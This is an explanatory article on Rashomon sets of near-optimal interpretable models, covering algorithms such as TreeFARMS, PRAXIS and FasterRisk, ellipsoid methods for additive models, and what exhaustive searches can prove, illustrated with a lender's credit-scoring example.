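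The single tree for the votes is surprising because Semenova and colleagues found one of the largest Rashomon ratios for that dataset, but the two definitions of the Rashomon set differ. A tolerance of five percentage points allows many trees, while a proportional tolerance is very strict when the best score is low. For example, a two-leaf tree with 4 percent errors scores 0.06, and 15 percent of that is 0.009, which is less than the penalty for one more leaf.

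Xin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary methods would find the same trees as TreeFARMS if run repeatedly on random subsets of the data for about as long. On COMPAS, random forests found about 69 trees in the Rashomon set per second and CART about 45, compared with 87,500 for TreeFARMS. On the FICO data, repeated runs of GOSDT found almost no trees in the set. Retraining a few models is therefore a poor way to look for a suitable small tree.

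A complete list also helps with the instability that Breiman saw in his trees when he removed a little data. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes $K$ of the $n$ records, the new best tree was already in the original set, provided that

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2K}{n\,\text{Obj}(t^*)},$$

where $t^*$ is the original best tree. For the lender's score of 0.263, a tolerance of 7.6 percent covers the removal of any ten borrowers. They also show how to choose a threshold so that the list includes every tree that does well on balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight. This helps when defaults are rare and a model could be accurate by predicting that everyone repays.

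### Additive models

A sparse additive model has real-valued weights, so nobody can list all the good ones. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the set by its shape instead. They divide each feature into bins, such as debt of 30 to 40 percent of income, and give each bin a weight. The loss includes a penalty for large weights and another for each change in weight between neighbouring bins.

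If the bins are fixed, the weights in the Rashomon set form a convex region (one without dents or holes). The algorithm fits the largest ellipsoid it can inside this region. It starts with the ellipsoid that would be exact if the loss were quadratic, as in the work on prototype networks. Then it repeatedly adjusts the centre and shape to increase the volume, while penalizing sampled points that fall outside the region.

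This takes between 300 and 1,100 seconds for one choice of bins. Users may also want simpler models with fewer bins, and merging two bins means requiring their weights to be equal. This requirement slices the ellipsoid with a plane, and a computer can find the resulting smaller ellipsoid in under a thousandth of a second.

Suppose the good weights for two neighbouring debt bins satisfy

$$40(w_1-0.2)^2+40(w_2-0.4)^2\le 1.$$

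If both weights equal $w$, the ellipsoid contains every value of $w$ from 0.25 to 0.35, so the lender can merge the bins. If the centres were 0.1 and 0.5 instead, the ellipsoid would contain no model with merged bins. With ten features and 30 bins, there are 184,756 ways to merge down to 20 bins, and the computer could check them all in about three minutes.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on data about re-arrest, credit, diabetes and intensive care. Their ellipsoids had a larger share of points in the true Rashomon set than alternatives of equal volume, including ellipsoids fitted to models from repeated training. The quick slices were about as good as ellipsoids computed from scratch, but the method fails if it merges too many bins.

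The ellipsoid also helps show which features of a curve are real. In the intensive care data, one model's curve for a measure of lung function had a deep dip at a value of about 330, which a doctor who saw only that model might have taken for a medical fact. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward jump. The bin containing that value held only about 0.012 percent of the records, so its weight could change greatly with almost no effect on the loss.

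### Scoring systems

For scoring systems, Rudin and colleagues recommend an algorithm called FasterRisk. The number of possible scorecards is finite but large. For example, there are about $10^{11}$ cards that use five of 23 features and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to 10. An ellipsoid is less helpful here because it may contain infinitely many models with real-valued weights but none with whole-number weights.

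FasterRisk collects a pool of good sparse models with real-valued weights, then looks for whole-number versions that remain accurate. This gives a user several scorecards to choose from, but not a complete list, so failing to find a good one among them doesn't prove that none exists.

### Faster searches for trees

TreeFARMS becomes slow or runs out of memory when there are many features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) compares several newer algorithms that address this. Like TreeFARMS, SORTeD finds the exact Rashomon set, but it uses less memory because it identifies each group of records by the questions that lead to it. *Near-optimal decision trees in a SPLIT second* (Babbar and colleagues, 2025) introduced faster methods that give up exactness, including LicketySPLIT and RESPLIT. LicketySPLIT builds a single tree. It tries every possible first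 question, completes each tree by rules of thumb, keeps the question that gave the best result, and repeats this for the questions further down the tree. RESPLIT approximates the Rashomon set by solving smaller problems exactly and combining the answers approximately.

Heile and colleagues propose their own algorithm, PRAXIS. They start from measurements by Semenova and colleagues, in which even "large" Rashomon sets were only about $10^{-37}$ percent of all trees. An exact search may have to examine a large part of the space to find this tiny share. An algorithm whose running time depended mostly on the number of good trees could be far faster.

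With its usual settings, PRAXIS takes time of order

$$|R|\,n\,k^3 d^3,$$

where $|R|$ is the number of trees in the Rashomon set, $n$ the number of records, $k$ the number of features and $d$ the depth limit. The earlier algorithms can take exponential time for each tree they return. Heile and colleagues prove that when the set is small enough, a standard exact search for just one best tree can take much longer in the worst case than PRAXIS needs to approximate the whole set.

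The speed of PRAXIS depends on good models being rare among all possible trees. This is compatible with the argument for simple models, which depends on there being many good models, because a set of a million trees is still a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$ possible trees.

### How PRAXIS decides what to discard

TreeFARMS discards a question if even the best imaginable trees below it would score too badly. PRAXIS uses a test that needs less computation. It builds an actual tree on each side of the question, using a modified version of LicketySPLIT, and discards the question if their combined objective value exceeds the limit.

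If each mistake counts as 1 and each leaf as 10, the lender's threshold of 0.276 becomes a limit of 276. Suppose a question about late payments leads to quick trees that score 150 on the left and 115 on the right. The total of 265 is under the limit, so PRAXIS keeps the question and searches further.

1. It gives the left side a budget of 276 − 115 = 161 and looks for all left-hand trees within it.
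2. If the best of these costs 140, the right side gets a budget of 276 − 140 = 136.
3. If the search on the right then finds a tree costing 110, the left budget rises to 166 and PRAXIS searches the left again.
4. It stops when neither budget can rise any further.

Now suppose a question about income leads to quick trees with objective values of 160 and 120. The total of 280 is over budget, so PRAXIS discards the question. If a left-hand tree with a value of 150 exists, the total could have been 270, which is within the budget, and PRAXIS has missed at least one member of the set. PRAXIS returns only trees that are within the budget, but it may miss some of them.

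Heile and colleagues prove conditions under which PRAXIS finds every model in the Rashomon set. For example, if the quick method's objective value is never more than 5 percent above the optimum on any part of the data, raising the budget by 5 percent guarantees a complete set. This condition is difficult to verify, since finding the optimum for every part is the slow calculation that PRAXIS avoids.

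### Recovery, speed and memory

PRAXIS was tested on 22 datasets where an exact algorithm could finish, to measure how much of the Rashomon set it recovers. The tests used trees of depth up to five, a tolerance of 3 percent and five random resamplings of each dataset. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, PRAXIS found the whole set on 20 of the datasets (to three decimal places), and the lowest average recovery for any dataset was 99.4 percent. With a penalty of 0.005, it found the whole set on 14, and the lowest average was 98.4 percent.

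The next table gives running times with a penalty of 0.02. A dash means the algorithm did not finish within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 12 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 49 s | 11 min | 9 min |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s | 39 min | 18 h | – |
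| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 43 min | 34 h | – |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | 37 h | – | – |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – | – |

PRAXIS also usually needs much less memory. On the diabetes data it used about 0.3 gigabytes, while TreeFARMS used 28. There are exceptions, such as the Madeline data, where PRAXIS used 29 gigabytes and RESPLIT used 27.

These large improvements matter for the Rashomon set argument because they allow searches with hundreds of yes-or-no features instead of a dozen or two. The evidence on recovery is weakest for the datasets where PRAXIS is most useful, because no exact result exists for comparison. PRAXIS did agree with an exact method on the best score for every dataset where both finished (up to 50 datasets).

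### Choosing a model from the set

A lender with a list of near-best trees still has to pick one. If it can state what it wants, such as a tree that doesn't use age, a computer can check the trees one by one. But people often recognize a flaw only when they see it in a tree.

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive display of thousands of decision trees. Its overview arranges the trees by their decision paths, so that those that begin with the same questions appear together. Clicking on a tree opens a window with its details, and users can place several windows side by side. They can also filter the trees by accuracy, robustness, simplicity or the features used.

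GAM Changer does something similar for a single additive model by letting people edit its curves. If a doctor knows that a dip in a curve is wrong, she can flatten it. Zhong and colleagues point out that GAM Changer doesn't guarantee the edited model will still perform well. Their method checks whether the edited model is inside the ellipsoid and, if it isn't, finds the closest model that is.

They illustrate this with the curve for blood pressure in the diabetes data, which jumps at a value of about 60. Finding a near-best model whose curve only decreases took 0.04 seconds. When they asked to remove the jump by raising the left side of the curve, no model in the ellipsoid matched exactly, and the closest one kept a small jump. Users can therefore quickly see whether a preference is compatible with the data.

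Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if the display organizes them well. This seems optimistic, since Zhong and colleagues treat it as an open question how anyone could take in the many possible choices of bins. The 31 people who edited prototype networks are some evidence that non-specialists can use such tools, but their task was to remove obvious coloured squares, which is different from choosing between reasonable credit models.

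The MIMOSA research programme at the University of Pisa aims to add more criteria for choosing a model. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) define measures of fairness, privacy and consistency with known causes. For example, a lender could reject any tree whose approval rates for two groups differ by more than a set amount. The researchers want to build these requirements into the search, along with ways to query and display large Rashomon sets, but they leave the algorithms and large-scale tests to future work. They also warn that a readable rule can reveal information about the people in the training data.

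### What an exhaustive search proves

An exact search can determine whether a finite class of simple models contains one that is accurate enough on a given dataset. Suppose a vendor that has never seen these records offers the lender a black box that gets 204 of the 1,000 borrowers wrong. The lender would accept a readable model with up to 20 more mistakes, so the cut-off is 224 mistakes. It is willing to read trees of depth three, which have at most eight leaves.

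The lender sets the penalty to 0.001 per leaf. Any tree with at most 224 mistakes and at most eight leaves then scores at most 0.224 + 0.008 = 0.232, so a complete list of trees with scores up to 0.232 includes every qualifying tree.

- The list includes a tree with 224 or fewer mistakes. An accurate simple model exists, and anyone can confirm it by counting the mistakes.
- The list is empty or includes only trees with more than 224 mistakes. No tree of depth three on these features is accurate enough for these records.

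Finding only the best-scoring tree might not be enough, because that tree can fail when another passes. For example, a two-leaf tree with 226 mistakes and a score of 0.228 would fail, while an eight-leaf tree with 222 mistakes and a score of 0.230 would pass. But if the best score is 0.240, no tree in the class passes, because each makes at least 232 mistakes, by the same reasoning as for the CORELS rule lists.

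This proof can show either that a suitable model exists or that none does, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. Under the rule Rudin discusses for black boxes, a regulator could ask the vendor for the result of the search. But only an exact algorithm, such as TreeFARMS or SORTeD, can prove that no suitable tree exists. PRAXIS, FasterRisk and the ellipsoid method can prove that a suitable model exists by producing one, but they may fail to find one that exists.

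### What the search leaves open

The result applies to 1,000 particular records, but the lender cares about new applicants. This matters less for a negative result, because the search fitted the trees to the same records that were used to test the black box, which gave the trees an advantage. If no tree came close to matching the black box despite that advantage, overfitting can't explain the gap.

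A positive result needs more caution, because part of the tree's success may be due to chance. The lender should test the tree on fresh cases, preferably after settling on that tree. If the lender instead tests all 1,365 trees in a set on 1,000 fresh cases and picks the best one, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence widens from 4.3 to 7.4 percentage points.

The search also depends on which yes-or-no questions represent the features. For the FICO data, Xin and colleagues used 17 questions, such as whether a rescaled external risk estimate is below 0.65. A tree that splits at 0.70 wasn't in the class, so the search could neither find it nor rule it out. For the coupon data, they kept the 15 questions that mattered most to a set of boosted trees. This could exclude a question that is useful only in a small tree.

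A lender can check with little computation whether its questions are too coarse. Suppose it groups borrowers who gave identical answers and counts, in each group, those with the less common outcome. If these counts add up to 230, every model that uses only these answers, even the most complicated neural network, makes at least 230 mistakes on these borrowers. The lender would then need better questions, and the failure of small trees would not be evidence against them. PRAXIS makes it computationally feasible to use finer questions, but if it finds no accurate small tree, that doesn't prove that none exists.

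The most important limitation is that TreeFARMS and PRAXIS normally compare trees with the best tree, not with the best black box, so a set of a million near-best trees is not evidence that trees are accurate. For example, when the label is the parity of ten bits, every small tree is wrong half the time. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the best-scoring tree is a single leaf, with a score of 0.51. A tolerance of 10 percent gives a threshold of 0.561, so the Rashomon set includes every tree with up to six leaves, all of them readable but no more accurate than random guessing.
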